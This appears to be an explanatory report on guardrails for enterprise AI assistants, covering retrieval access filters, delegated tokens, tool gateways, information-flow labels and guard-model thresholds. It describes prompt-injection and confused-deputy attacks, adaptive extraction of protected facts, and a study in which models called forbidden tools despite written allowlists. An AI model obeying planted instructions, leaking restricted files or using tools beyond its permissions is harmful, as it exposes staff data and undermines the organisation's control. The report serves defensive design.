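# Guardrails for enterprise language models: access control, output limits and the faithfulness of explanations

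## How an enterprise assistant handles a request and where guardrails act

An enterprise assistant is a language model that an organisation has connected to its own documents, mail and business software, so that staff or customers can make requests in ordinary language. A prominent example is Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. Because the assistant can search an organisation's files and act on what it finds, organisations add guardrails, which are checks inside or around the assistant that can allow, change or block a request, a piece of data, an action or an answer.

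*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024), an early survey of the field, describes guardrails as programmable, rule-based systems that sit between users and the model. A guardrail compares the model's input and output with prewritten rules, then lets the text through, blocks it or shows a warning. The requirements listed in the survey cover toxicity, invented facts, fairness, privacy and legality, among others, but not who is asking. The survey even says that data privacy can be a milder concern inside a company than in public. This is a reasonable starting point for a chatbot with no access to private files, but it works less well for an assistant that can open personnel records.

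Suppose an employee called Brenda asks her company's HR assistant to help write her performance goals for the first quarter. The company's files include a confidential restructuring plan under which her post ends in February. The example comes from a comic video described in a Fortune article, *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026). In the video, Copilot finds a file named "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and advises Brenda to think about goals that suit her departure. Brenda is fictional, but the example is useful because her question is ordinary, so a guardrail that checks for bad behaviour would not flag it.

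### From sign-in to log

The assistant has to identify whose permissions apply before Brenda enters a request. According to Microsoft, Copilot follows the company's existing sign-in rules: multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and Conditional Access, which can require, for example, a device that meets the company's security standards. A check at this step can use her identity and device, but not what she will ask or which files the assistant will retrieve. Brenda is an employee using a company laptop, so she passes.

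Her request then reaches the input check. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process*, a guide to the company's open toolkit for building guardrails, such a check can reject the request and stop all further processing, or alter the text, for instance by masking personal data. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a research system for small language models. Its input check first compares the request with a list of known harmless patterns and admits it at once if it matches. Otherwise, the check rejects the request if it matches a forbidden pattern or if a small classifier detects an attempt to manipulate the model. "Help me write my Q1 goals" would rightly pass. The check examines only the words of the request, and the restructuring plan is not yet involved.

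It enters at retrieval, when the assistant searches the company's documents and places the results in the model's input, a step Microsoft calls grounding. Copilot searches through Microsoft Graph, the service that links a company's mail, chats, documents and calendars. Microsoft says Copilot reaches only data that the user can already open. If the plan's access list leaves Brenda out, the plan never reaches the model, and the model cannot repeat it. If the list includes her, the search may well return the plan, since a document with an end date for her post is directly relevant to her goals.

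According to John, someone like Brenda usually gets onto the list through sites shared with the whole company, public links, or group memberships that nobody has reviewed in years. This is called oversharing, meaning permissions that let people open more than their work requires. A check at retrieval can compare Brenda's permissions with the file's, and it can read a sensitivity label, a mark such as "confidential" that other software is meant to obey. However, it cannot detect whether a permission was intended or forgotten. Putting "Don't Share" in a file name does not change who can open the file.

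A company can add a stricter rule at this step. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, the documentation of the same toolkit, describes retrieval checks that can drop a passage or mask parts of it before the model receives it. An HR department could use one to exclude every passage labelled "confidential" when the assistant helps with personal goals. Other checks at this step don't concern permission. The retrieval stage that Zhou and colleagues built checks whether the search results match the request closely enough to support an answer, and the restructuring plan would probably pass.

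The model now receives Brenda's request with the retrieved passages and writes a reply. Any guardrail at this step lies in the model's training. Developers can train a model on human ratings of its answers, or against a written set of principles, so that it tends to refuse certain things. A model trained this way might recognise the plan from its heading and leave it out of the reply. But the model works only from text, so unless the developers include Brenda's role and the file's access rules in its input, it can only guess whether she is an employee about to lose her post or the HR manager who wrote the plan. The input may also contain a prompt injection, which is text in a document or message that the model wrongly treats as instructions. *AgentTrust* (2026), a proposal for checking the actions of AI agents, therefore treats training as one layer and adds an external verifier to catch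 the mistakes that a trained model still makes.

Some requests end in an action as well as an answer. Brenda's assistant might offer to save the finished goals in the HR system, where her manager and perhaps a few colleagues can read them. To do so, the model proposes a tool call, a structured instruction to another program, which a guardrail can inspect before it runs. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace what agents do, lists what such a check can examine: whether the assistant may use the tool, whether the user wanted the action, whether the arguments are well formed, whether sensitive fields come from trusted sources, and whether the action breaks a policy. Here, the check could find that Brenda asked only for a draft and did not ask to submit it. It could also block a goals document that contains a sentence from the restructuring plan, if the system has tracked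 where each sentence came from. The check cannot undo the model's access to text it has already read, and it does not run if the answer needs no tool.

The output check runs last, just before the answer reaches the user, and unlike earlier steps it has the answer's full text. In Copilot, Microsoft calls this step post-processing and includes further checks for responsible AI, security, compliance and privacy. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which presents a guardrail design for agents, gives the output check a list of prohibited behaviours, including disclosing confidential information. It notes that the check may stop a bad response even when an attack has already influenced the agent.

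The leak could still get past it, because "Your role ends in February; consider transition-focused goals" contains nothing abusive or dangerous. Another common output check, called a grounding check, compares the claims in an answer with the retrieved passages. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026), an account of an enterprise system, reports that the system's grounding check caught roughly 12–15% of the claims in a small IBM model's unfiltered output because it could not trace them to any passage. The sentence about Brenda's role would pass such a check because it can be traced to a passage.

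To catch it, the output check needs a record that the passage came from a confidential file and that Brenda is the reader. An experiment by Zhou and colleagues gives some idea of how losing information between steps affects such a check. They left every check in place but withheld the retrieved passages from the output check. Over 200 examples, the share of correct release decisions fell from 96.0% to 69.5%, mostly because the check blocked a third of all answers, up from 5.5%. Their output check judged whether answers were factually supported, not whether the reader was permitted to see them, so the figures don't carry over to Brenda's case, but the dependence on earlier steps plausibly does.

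Finally, the system writes a log entry. Microsoft says that a Copilot entry records the user, the time, the application, and each file or message that Copilot accessed. It also includes the sensitivity label of each item, any policy that blocked access, and a flag for a suspected prompt injection. An investigator who wanted to know how Brenda found out could therefore see that Copilot had opened the restructuring file while answering her, but might not find the conversation in the log. For assistants that companies build with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Microsoft says that the audit log holds only an identifier for the transcript, and that a separate product attempts to fetch the text. A log entry is written too late to prevent the disclosure it records, but it can help the company find the open permission and close it before the next person asks.

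### May she see it, is it safe, and why did the system decide that?

People often confuse three questions about guardrails: whether this person may see this data, whether the answer is safe to give, and why the system decided as it did. Brenda's case shows the difference. The text of the answer about February is harmless, but whether she may see it depends on the company's rules. If a check blocks it, the reason shown on her screen may not be the real one.

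Companies had ways to decide permissions long before they had language models. NIST, the US standards institute, defines *role-based access control (RBAC)* as a model in which permitted actions belong to roles rather than to individual people. Anyone in the role "HR director", for example, may open restructuring files. Attribute-based access control allows finer distinctions. According to NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (2014), the system checks attributes of the user, the resource, the operation and sometimes the circumstances against a policy. Such a policy might open the restructuring plan only to HR staff who are working on that restructuring, and only from a company device.

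A policy engine is the software that computes the answer from the written rules. The enforcement point is where the answer takes effect, and NIST's glossary entry *PEP* distinguishes it from the point that makes the decision. The distinction matters when the connection between the two breaks. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues let the input check keep making and recording the same decisions but stopped enforcing them, so rejected requests still went on to the model. The share of harmful requests that the system intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

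The safety question usually goes to a guard model, a separate model that judges requests, answers or actions against a policy. A guard model for harmful content typically gives a score, and the company picks the threshold. Krantz and Jonker explain in *What are AI guardrails?*, an overview for IBM, that lowering the threshold catches more problems but also flags more innocent text. No threshold for abusive language can distinguish Brenda from the HR director, because both would receive the same inoffensive sentence.

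*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter for harmful content can miss requests that are forbidden for lack of permission. The researchers varied only the evidence about who had authorised an operation, such as a refund, so that the policy permitted it in half of the cases and forbade it in the other half. A guard model with a fixed list of harmful-content categories let through all 80 permitted requests, but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. The researchers included this model as a control, and it was not designed to check permission, but a company that relies on a content filter to control access would be making the same mistake of treating safe content as permission. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for supervising AI that changes computer infrastructure, gives a similar example in which a change to access rights can look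 normal and still undermine the separation of duties, the rule that prevents one person from, for example, both requesting and approving a payment.

Permission decisions can go wrong in two ways. An incorrect approval allows a request that the policy forbids, as when Brenda receives the plan although the rules exclude her. A false denial refuses a request that the policy permits, as when the HR director cannot open her own plan. Jing and colleagues point out that false denials can also weaken protection, because users who keep running into them may switch the guardrail off or grant broader permissions, leaving the company less protected than before.

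Brenda's case gets murkier when it comes to reasons. Suppose the output check blocks the answer and the assistant writes, "I can't share this because it concerns a confidential personnel matter." That is a rationale, a written justification that a model produces with its decision, and it is plausible: it fits the situation and a reader would accept it. An explanation is faithful only if it reports what actually produced the decision. Perhaps the check reacted to the word "restructuring" and would have blocked a question about restructuring a spreadsheet. Perhaps there was no judgement at all. Jing and colleagues found that many of the blocked operations in their experiments came from reviews that the software could not read, and their system treated an unreadable review as a block. Any talk of confidentiality would then be an invention, however sensible it sounded. (Zhou and colleagues use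 "faithfulness" for something else, namely whether the retrieved passages support an answer.)

A record of the mechanism is more reliable. For every decision to block or pass, the log that Zhou and colleagues describe stores the step responsible, the rule or threshold it applied, the evidence it used and the outcome. When a written rule has fired, that rule is the reason for the decision. When a guard model has returned the word "unsafe", the log contains the verdict but not what in the text led to it. Researchers have to test that separately, for instance by removing the words the guard model cited as its reason and checking whether the verdict changes.

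There are three main views on where a company should enforce its rules. The first is that enforcement belongs outside the model, in policy engines and gateways that withhold a restructuring plan or refuse an action regardless of what the model writes. The second is that a guard model should judge requests, answers and actions, because written rules cannot anticipate everything people will ask or a model will say. The third is that the assistant itself should be trained to consider who is asking and withhold what that person is not allowed to know.

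## Enforcing access rules outside the model

One reason to enforce access rules outside the model is that a model cannot repeat a document it never received or operate a program it has no connection to. If ordinary software withholds the restructuring plan before the model begins to write, neither Brenda's wording nor the quality of the model's training matters.

Giving the model everything and relying on it to withhold restricted material is risky, because its answers vary from one run to the next and part of its input comes from strangers, in emails and shared files. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) therefore proposes a strict test, which is to assume that an attacker already controls every word the model writes and then ask what the attacker can reach. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind, so they have a commercial interest in the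 conclusion. Still, *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026), written by two Red Hat employees, starts from much the same assumption. Its design assumes that the model may leak anything it reads, so the system has to remove forbidden material before it assembles the model's input.

Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, compares access control for language models with access control in databases. When an application shows customers only their own orders, the database enforces that restriction on every query instead of relying on a written request to leave out other customers' orders. An administrator can also read a rule enforced outside the model, test it with invented users, and keep it when the company switches to another model.

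The argument covers only what reaches the model when someone makes a request. If the company had trained the model on the restructuring plan, the model might reproduce parts of it no matter how strict the search was. Arceo and Narsing exclude this case from their guarantee.

### Filtering documents before the model reads them

*A Simple Architecture for Enterprise Large Language Model Applications* (Özgür and Uygun, 2024) describes an early design that tries to control access both to documents found by search and to models trained on company files. Every document carries a list of roles that may read it and one security level, from unclassified up to NATO's "cosmic top secret". Every user has one or more roles and one clearance, and a search covers only the documents that match both. For models trained on company files, Özgür and Uygun propose a separate expert model for each combination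 of role and level, so four roles and five levels would require twenty models. The system consults only the experts that the user is entitled to. Özgür and Uygun ran no experiments, and twenty models would be expensive to train and keep current. Arceo and Narsing instead use one model for all users and control only what enters its input.

That control has to fit into the way retrieval works. The software splits each document into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It stores these lists in a vector index. When Brenda asks a question, the software converts her question in the same way and looks for the nearest passages. Nothing in this procedure measures permission. Arceo and Narsing write the missing condition as a formula. For a query *q* from a user *u*, the system should return only those documents *d* for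 which

relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit

where *θ* is the minimum relevance and *P* is the access policy. They tested the second half on three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal) with 100 documents each. Without the policy condition, 98–100% of 300 requests for another department's documents returned at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did.

The first figure is unsurprising, since the requests asked for those documents. A test of 90 further requests that tried to manipulate the model is more useful. Between 62% and 80% of them retrieved forbidden passages without the policy condition, and again none did with it, because the search checks permission without using the model. The check added about 19 milliseconds, while a commercial model took three to seven seconds to answer.

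When the system applies the access condition strongly affects which passages it can return. Suppose Brenda may read 20% of the company's documents and the assistant wants ten passages. If the system filters after the search, it fetches the ten nearest passages in the whole company and drops those she may not see. If permitted documents are spread evenly through the results, she gets two passages, and the system would have to fetch about fifty to return ten. An even spread is an optimistic assumption. A question about restructuring mostly matches HR files that Brenda may not read, so she might get nothing, even though a useful page she may read ranks sixtieth. If the system filters before or during the search, it searches only her 20% and returns the ten nearest passages.

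Arceo and Narsing measured the loss as recall, the share of correct passages that the search returned. Their late filter fetched five times as many candidates as it needed. Recall was perfect with 100 passages in the index, but it fell to 0.1 with 1,000 and to 0.002 with 50,000. These figures equal exactly 100 divided by the number of passages, a pattern that real documents are unlikely to produce, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. No forbidden passage got through, but users got bad answers, which is also a security problem if they respond by asking for wider permissions. Jing and colleagues gave the same warning about false denials.

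Experts also consider the late filter less safe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates it "Insufficient alone", because the index has already returned the forbidden passage and only one piece of code keeps it from the model. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, simulated bugs in that code. Two of 1,000 queries leaked another customer's data when the application did the filtering, and none leaked when the database applied the condition to each row. Budigi and Sirigiri chose the bugs, so the rate isn't good evidence of how often real systems leak. But a filter that the database adds automatically applies even to searches that a programmer forgot to filter in the application.

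*Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of protected retrieval, cites one study in which fetching first and filtering afterwards exposed unauthorised passages in 86.1% of queries. This is hard to reconcile with Arceo and Narsing's late filter, which let nothing through, unless "exposed" includes passages that the search fetched and the filter then removed. The survey also gives reason for caution about all such results, because 96% of its 26 studies on access control report a net improvement, and across the whole survey researchers almost always tested their own defences against attacks they had set up themselves.

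Filtering early also has drawbacks. Searching a large vector index usually means following links from one passage to similar ones, and those links may lead through passages the user isn't allowed to see. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes indexes with extra links that keep the permitted passages connected, and separate indexes for separate roles. With separate indexes, a passage that ten roles share is stored ten times. The paper also notes that one common index with a late filter is more efficient when a user may read most of the collection. For an HR director with access to 95% of the files, the filter would remove an average of half a passage from every ten retrieved.

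*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines the methods in its example, with an early filter for most documents, a late filter after it, and separate storage for the most restricted class. This seems sensible because the late filter then only has to catch the early filter's mistakes and no longer leaves the user with fewer results.

Every version depends on correct permissions. When the software reads a file into the index, it usually also copies the list of people who may open it, and that copy can go out of date. Suppose an administrator removes Brenda from the restructuring plan's list on Monday morning and the software next reads the file on Tuesday night. Until then, the assistant may show her the plan although she can no longer open it herself. In April 2026, engineers at Microsoft described this delay in a system they had built for a customer, who accepted it up to a fixed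 limit. They recommend updating the index more often for sensitive files, or having the document store trigger an update as soon as permissions change.

Group membership raises the same problem. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search* describes a search service that copies each file's access list during indexing. The query then carries the user's sign-in token, and the service looks up the user's groups in Microsoft's directory at that moment. According to AWS's *Document-level access controls*, Amazon's Bedrock service receives the user's email address and determines group membership from data it collected earlier. If the company removes Brenda from the HR group, Azure should apply the change to her next question, while Bedrock would apply it after its next data collection. Developers can also query SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, directly, which avoids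 the copied list.

The permission check can also fail. Microsoft says that if Azure cannot reach the directory, the service returns an error and no results, so an outage leaves Brenda without an answer but doesn't show her the plan. Wrong permission data is harder to notice. Liu and colleagues mention defences that remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5–10% of the documents' labels, and an index will copy an access list even if it is too permissive.

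### Whose authority the assistant uses

A filter can stop Brenda from receiving the plan, but it doesn't stop a prompt injection in a file she is allowed to read. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, raises this objection to checking identity only before retrieval. The damage the injection can do depends on the permissions the assistant acts with.

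Many companies begin with a service account, a login that belongs to a piece of software. Sathiesh Veera, an architect at AT&T, said on the podcast SE Radio that teams first gave AI agents the kind of account they already used to install software. Such accounts have wide access and generally don't expire. If Brenda's assistant uses one, the HR system receives a valid login with permission to open everything, and only the assistant's own code limits the results to what Brenda may see. A hidden request for payroll data in a supplier's email could then succeed. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf.

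With delegated credentials, the assistant acts under Brenda's authority instead. When she signs in, the company's identity service issues a token, a short signed record that names her. The assistant exchanges it for a second token, which records that the assistant is acting for Brenda, permits only what the task needs (reading her goals folder, for instance) and expires soon. The HR system verifies the signature and applies those limits. The hidden request for payroll data now fails, because Brenda has no access to payroll and the token doesn't grant it. OAuth Token Exchange, an internet standard, already supports tokens that record whom a program is acting for.

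Veera recommends giving each agent its own identity, with roles like those of an employee. A customer-support agent might be allowed to read only help articles and a few details about the customer. This access is much narrower than that of a general service account, but it doesn't distinguish between the people who use the agent. The approach therefore works better for a help desk where everyone may read the same articles than for an HR assistant that serves both Brenda and her director.

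He also describes a failure to keep customers' data separate. Asana, which makes project-management software, released a connector for outside AI tools, and some customers could retrieve other companies' information through it. By his account, the fault affected about 1,000 customers and was discovered within a month. Asana gave few details of its repair, so it is unclear which kind of credential would have prevented the leak. But the case shows that a connector needs the same access checks as the application behind it.

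Dantuluri and Sundi built a broker, a program that stands between agents and tools and issues a new token whenever one agent passes work to another. The new token can have fewer permissions than the old one but never more, and it works only for the agent that received it, so a thief cannot use it from elsewhere. In 2,000 simulated handovers, a compromised agent with a broad, passed-on credential could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated company, compared with an average of 1.5 when the broker was used.

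Much of the contrast comes from the simulation's design, which gave the broad credential access to everything. Real companies should still find that an agent's reach under the broker depends on its task and doesn't grow with the company. The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged or altered tokens in the tests, and each decision took a few millionths of a second. One attack did work, in which someone able to impersonate the agent used its stolen token. The tests didn't use a live language model, and the broker cannot recognise misuse that stays within the task. If the token lets the assistant send Brenda's goals to any colleague, a planted instruction can still make it send them to the wrong one.

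Current practice falls well short of this. Dantuluri and Sundi examined LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three common toolkits for building agents, and found that none limits an agent's authority by default. They also cite a study of 7,973 public servers that offer tools to AI agents, which found that more than 40% exposed tools without requiring a sign-in.

### Checking tools when the agent lists them and when it calls them

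Those servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to list the available tools and call them. Uppala built a gateway that handles both steps. Every tool has a tag such as "payments" or "analytics", every agent carries a signed token with its role, and a policy file states which tags each role may use. When an analytics agent requests the list, the gateway returns only analytics tools. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway checks again, because the model could name a tool that wasn't on its list, by guessing or because planted text supplied the name. In a local test, the gateway typically took about 1.5 milliseconds to produce a list.

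Uppala tested whether a written instruction would work as well, using 507 tools modelled on real services and 200 tasks in which the most suitable tool was forbidden. Some tasks asked openly for the forbidden operation, some only implied it, some included a false claim of seniority, and the rest led up to it with a harmless first step. Three models attempted all 200 tasks under three conditions: seeing every tool without guidance, seeing every tool along with a written list of the permitted ones and a ban on all others, and seeing only the tools the gateway returned. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model called a forbidden tool.

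| Model | No guidance | Written allowlist | Behind the gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.5% | 37.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.5% | 11.5% | 0% |

As Uppala says, the zeros follow from the gateway's design. Behind the gateway, the models chose from a list without forbidden tools, so only a bug could have produced a different result. The zeros confirm that the gateway works as designed but don't measure how the models behave. The guarantee also assumes that the tags are correct and that nobody has stolen the key that signs the tokens.

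The written allowlist column is the main finding, but it probably overstates the danger. Uppala forced the models to call a tool in every task, so a cautious model couldn't decline or ask a question. The models were also small, and he tried only one wording of the instruction. A stronger model with a better instruction might do better, but it's hard to guess by how much from these results, because Qwen broke the written rule nine times as often as Llama even though they are almost the same size. An administrator who relied on the instruction would have to test each new model, and the tests could only estimate how often it breaks the rule, not guarantee that it never will.

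Uppala also measured how the gateway affects legitimate work, this time letting the models choose whether to call a tool. On 140 permitted tasks, Llama's success rate rose from 77.9% with the written allowlist to 82.1% behind the gateway, while Qwen's fell from 60.7% to 48.6%. Haiku completed fewer than a fifth of the tasks under every condition, so we can conclude little from its results. The gateway denied no permitted calls. Uppala attributes the changes to the different sets of tools visible to the models, which would mean that a shorter list can help one model and hinder another.

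A further 100 requests couldn't be fulfilled with the permitted tools, so the right response was to call none. Behind the gateway, Haiku made no call in 99% of these cases and Qwen in 86%, but Llama in only 29%. In the other 71%, Llama called a permitted tool that couldn't do the job. A gateway can prevent an analytics agent from issuing a refund, but not from making a pointless entry in the analytics system. Haiku also made no call in 99% of cases with the written allowlist, which suggests that the forced choice inflated its rate of forbidden calls in the main experiment.

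Uppala's gateway decides by role and tag, so it treats every use of a permitted tool alike. *AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose rules can also depend on the details of a call, the address it goes to and the earlier steps in the session. For example, a company could let its agent read customer records and send email, but forbid email to outside addresses once the agent has opened a customer record. Each rule can allow the call, deny it or send it for review. Luo and colleagues report no measurements, so it is unclear how often such rules would stop legitimate work.

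Where the decision is enforced also matters. In AgentGuard, a server makes the decision and a small component in the agent's own program enforces it. Arceo and Narsing warn that when the user's side controls enforcement, someone who alters the program can skip the check. They run the whole sequence of model and tool calls on the company's server, which added about three seconds per request in their tests. A company that trusts everyone who runs its agents might reasonably choose the faster design.

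### Labels that follow the information

Filters, tokens and gateways mostly examine one step at a time. If an HR director is allowed to open the restructuring plan and to email the whole staff, a system that checks these steps separately lets her assistant read the plan and then email its contents to everyone. Information-flow control tracks data across steps by attaching a label to each piece. Anything the assistant derives from several pieces inherits the strictest label among them.

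Take three labels and give them numbers: public (0), internal (1) and confidential (2). The rule for anything that the assistant writes is

label(output) = max(label(input 1), …, label(input *n*))

and the output may go to a destination only if its label is no higher than the destination's clearance. Now suppose the HR director asks for a message to all staff about new desks. The assistant reads the company's published address (0), the floor plan (1) and, because it also mentions desks, the restructuring plan (2). The message gets the label max(0, 1, 2) = 2. The staff mailing list has a clearance of 1, so the system stops the message. If the assistant had read only the address and the floor plan, the label would have been 1 and the message could have gone out to staff, though not onto the public website, which has a clearance of 0.

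The system decides this without reading the message, and the label stays on an answer whatever words the model uses, so rephrasing a secret doesn't help. Filters that look for copied text can miss a rephrased secret. Liu and colleagues tested one that removes any run of eight words matching a protected document. It eliminated long verbatim copies, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model.

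The system also stops harmless messages. It blocks the note about desks because the assistant read the restructuring plan, even though the note may contain nothing from it. Labels can only rise during a conversation, so once the assistant has read a confidential file, everything it writes afterwards in that conversation is labelled confidential. Someone with authority then has to read the text and lower its label, or the assistant has to start again without the file. The number of tasks a company loses this way depends largely on how it labels its files and how much the assistant reads that it doesn't need.

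Researchers adapted these ideas to AI agents in two designs from 2025, which Dantuluri and Sundi summarise. FIDES, by Costa, Köpf and colleagues, carries data labels through the agent's work and enforces the rules outside the model. Besides confidentiality, its labels cover integrity, meaning whether the data comes from a source the company trusts. Integrity labels address planted instructions. If an account number comes from a stranger's email, a payment that uses the number inherits the email's low integrity, and a rule can block the payment.

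CaMeL, by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, works out the necessary steps from the user's request alone, before anything untrusted can influence them, and then holds the agent to that plan. For "send my goals to my manager", the plan would be to find the goals, look up the manager's address and send the document. A hidden instruction in the goals document cannot add a fourth step, and tags on the data limit where each piece may go. The approach works less well for requests whose steps depend on what a document says. If the user writes "Do whatever the facilities team asks for in this email", the system can plan almost nothing from the request, and letting the email supply the steps would remove the protection.

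*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, a 2026 successor to CaMeL with two of the same authors, goes further by hiding the untrusted parts of a web page so that the agent never processes them. The agent therefore cannot follow instructions in those parts, but it also cannot use a customer review or a forum answer that appears there. According to Dantuluri and Sundi, the paper acknowledges that misleading data in a trusted part of the page can still steer the agent. *PAuth*, also from 2026, addresses part of that problem by letting the receiving server verify that a value, such as a payment amount, legitimately follows from the user's request.

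### What a rule cannot judge

All these mechanisms compare identities, tags and labels. One objection is that permission often depends on what a text means or why someone wants it, which can't be determined by comparing labels.

Some designs try to include purpose in the access rules. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposal for governing enterprise AI, would make retrieval depend on the business purpose of a request as well as on the user's identity and role. A user who is asked for a purpose can type anything, so it works better to rely on the company's existing records of who is working on what. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an officer may see claim 4471 because it is in her queue, but may not see claim 4472. The queue records her purpose as an attribute that a policy engine can check. However, the rule checks only whether the claim is in her queue, so it would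 also let her open claim 4471 out of curiosity if it concerned her neighbour.

The meaning of a text is harder to turn into an attribute. A confidential plan may contain a paragraph that anyone could read, and two harmless documents may reveal a secret when read together. A model can judge the content instead, but this brings back the risk of errors. *ARBITER* (2025), which uses a language model to filter by role, reached 85% accuracy, and according to Liu and colleagues it did slightly worse than a simple fixed filter. They also cite a confidentiality filter that found only about 74% of the relevant cases when users left out the project's name.

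Liu and colleagues also point out that a system can block every unauthorised retrieval and still leak a document when working for someone who is allowed to see it. Better filtering cannot solve this problem. An HR director needs the restructuring plan, for example, but her AI assistant might quote it in a message to the wrong person. Information-flow labels help if the company has labelled the plan and the mailing list correctly. Only 16 of the 118 studies in the survey cover authorised users as a possible source of leaks.

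So the objection shows that access rules are not enough, but it is a much weaker reason to replace them with a model. A model that replaces the rules could mistakenly show Brenda any file in the company, while one that judges only material that has already passed the rules could at worst show her something she could have opened herself.

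## Guard models that screen requests and answers

An employee can misuse an assistant without breaking any access rules. Suppose Brenda's manager asks it to draft a series of emails that will make her unhappy enough to resign before February. The assistant needs only her name, her job title and the manager's own mailbox. He is allowed to use all of these, so filters, tokens and gateways would let every step through. Software can detect the purpose of the emails only by interpreting the text.

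A list of forbidden words wouldn't help much. An email could be cruel without containing any of the words, while the list would flag a technician who asks how to kill a frozen process. Alibaba's Qwen Team trained the guard model in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) on pairs of similar sentences, such as "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", so that it would not treat the word "make" as a warning sign.

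*Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) reports the same weakness in public collections of labelled text, where many labels were based on keywords. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, reread 48,218 texts in context and propose new labels. It changed 20.9% of the labels, 9,738 from violation to harmless and 341 the other way. The researchers checked only samples of these changes, so some are probably wrong. But the imbalance suggests that most errors in keyword labels are harmless texts marked as violations. The main argument for using a guard model is that it can take the surrounding words into account and classify sentences that no rule-writer anticipated.

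### From policy to action

A guard model needs a definition of what to flag. Qwen3Guard has nine categories: violence, other illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political misinformation, copyright violation and, for requests only, attempts to override the assistant's instructions. The guard receives the category definitions and the conversation, then returns a verdict and a category. When it classifies an answer, it also reports whether the assistant refused.

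A guard model can screen only the text it receives. "Yes, twice that amount would be enough" could be about lawn fertiliser or a poison, and a guard that receives the answer without the question cannot tell which. Oracle, which offers guardrails with its cloud service, warns developers not to assume that every call to a model passes through the guard. To detect instructions planted in retrieved documents or tool results, developers have to send that material to the guard along with the user's request.

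Many guards also produce a score, *s*, for how likely a text *x* is to violate the policy. The company chooses a threshold *τ*, and the system acts when

*s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*

One way to choose *τ* is to run the guard on text known to be harmless. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) used 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and set each guard's threshold so that it flagged 1% of them. Without a common limit, a guard could look better than the others just by flagging more prompts. A company would do better to use its own harmless requests, since its staff don't write like the public.

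The guard's verdict takes effect only when the application acts on it. Oracle describes the verdict as a signal that the application can use to block the text, warn the user, redact part of the text, record the event or ask a person to review it. On some of Oracle's servers, a company can choose between a mode that only reports and one that blocks. It makes sense to start with the reporting mode and count the false alarms, because there may be many.

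### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 500 violate the company's policy. The guard catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless requests. It stops 475 violations and misses 25. But 2% of the 99,500 harmless requests is 1,990, so the guard blocks 2,465 requests in all, and only about 19% of those blocks are right. In general,

share of blocks that are right = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

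where *p* is the share of requests that violate the policy, *r* is the share of violations that the guard catches and *f* is the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. Here, that gives 0.00475 / (0.00475 + 0.0199), or 0.19.

Published scores can hide this problem because test sets usually contain a much higher share of violations than ordinary office work. Most evaluations report an F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct, and is low if either is low. On a test with 500 violations and 500 harmless requests, the same guard would wrongly flag only 10 requests and have an F1 score of 96%, compared with 32% on the company's 100,000 requests.

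The company could raise the threshold. If this cut wrong flags to 0.1% and the catch rate to 70%, the guard would block about 100 harmless requests and stop 350 violations, so 78% of its blocks would be correct. It would also miss 150 violations instead of 25. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the violations do, since a company might accept many false alarms to stop one fraudulent payment but not to stop one rude email.

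A guard model will probably raise more false alarms for some staff than for others. HR investigators quote insults, lawyers describe crimes and security teams discuss malware, so a guard that wrongly flags 2% of requests overall could wrongly flag a much larger share of theirs.

### Fixed categories, written policies and dialogue rules

Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models, learn their harm categories during training. A company can install them quickly because it doesn't have to write a policy, but their categories may not fit its business. For example, a bank might forbid its assistant to recommend investments, which none of Qwen3Guard's nine categories covers.

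Even where the categories fit, organisations disagree about how strict to be. Qwen3Guard therefore has a third verdict, "controversial", between safe and unsafe. The Qwen Team created examples for it by training strict and lenient versions of the guard and marking the texts that the two classified differently. A company can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

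In the team's own tests, the largest version had an F1 score of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode on Aegis, a public set of labelled requests. On OpenAI's moderation set, loose mode scored higher, with 81.3% against 68.8% in strict mode. The guard was the same in both tests, so the difference came from what the people who labelled the data considered unsafe. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* suggests that the labels differ because some test sets allow borderline requests and rely on the assistant to answer them safely, while others treat such requests as unsafe from the start.

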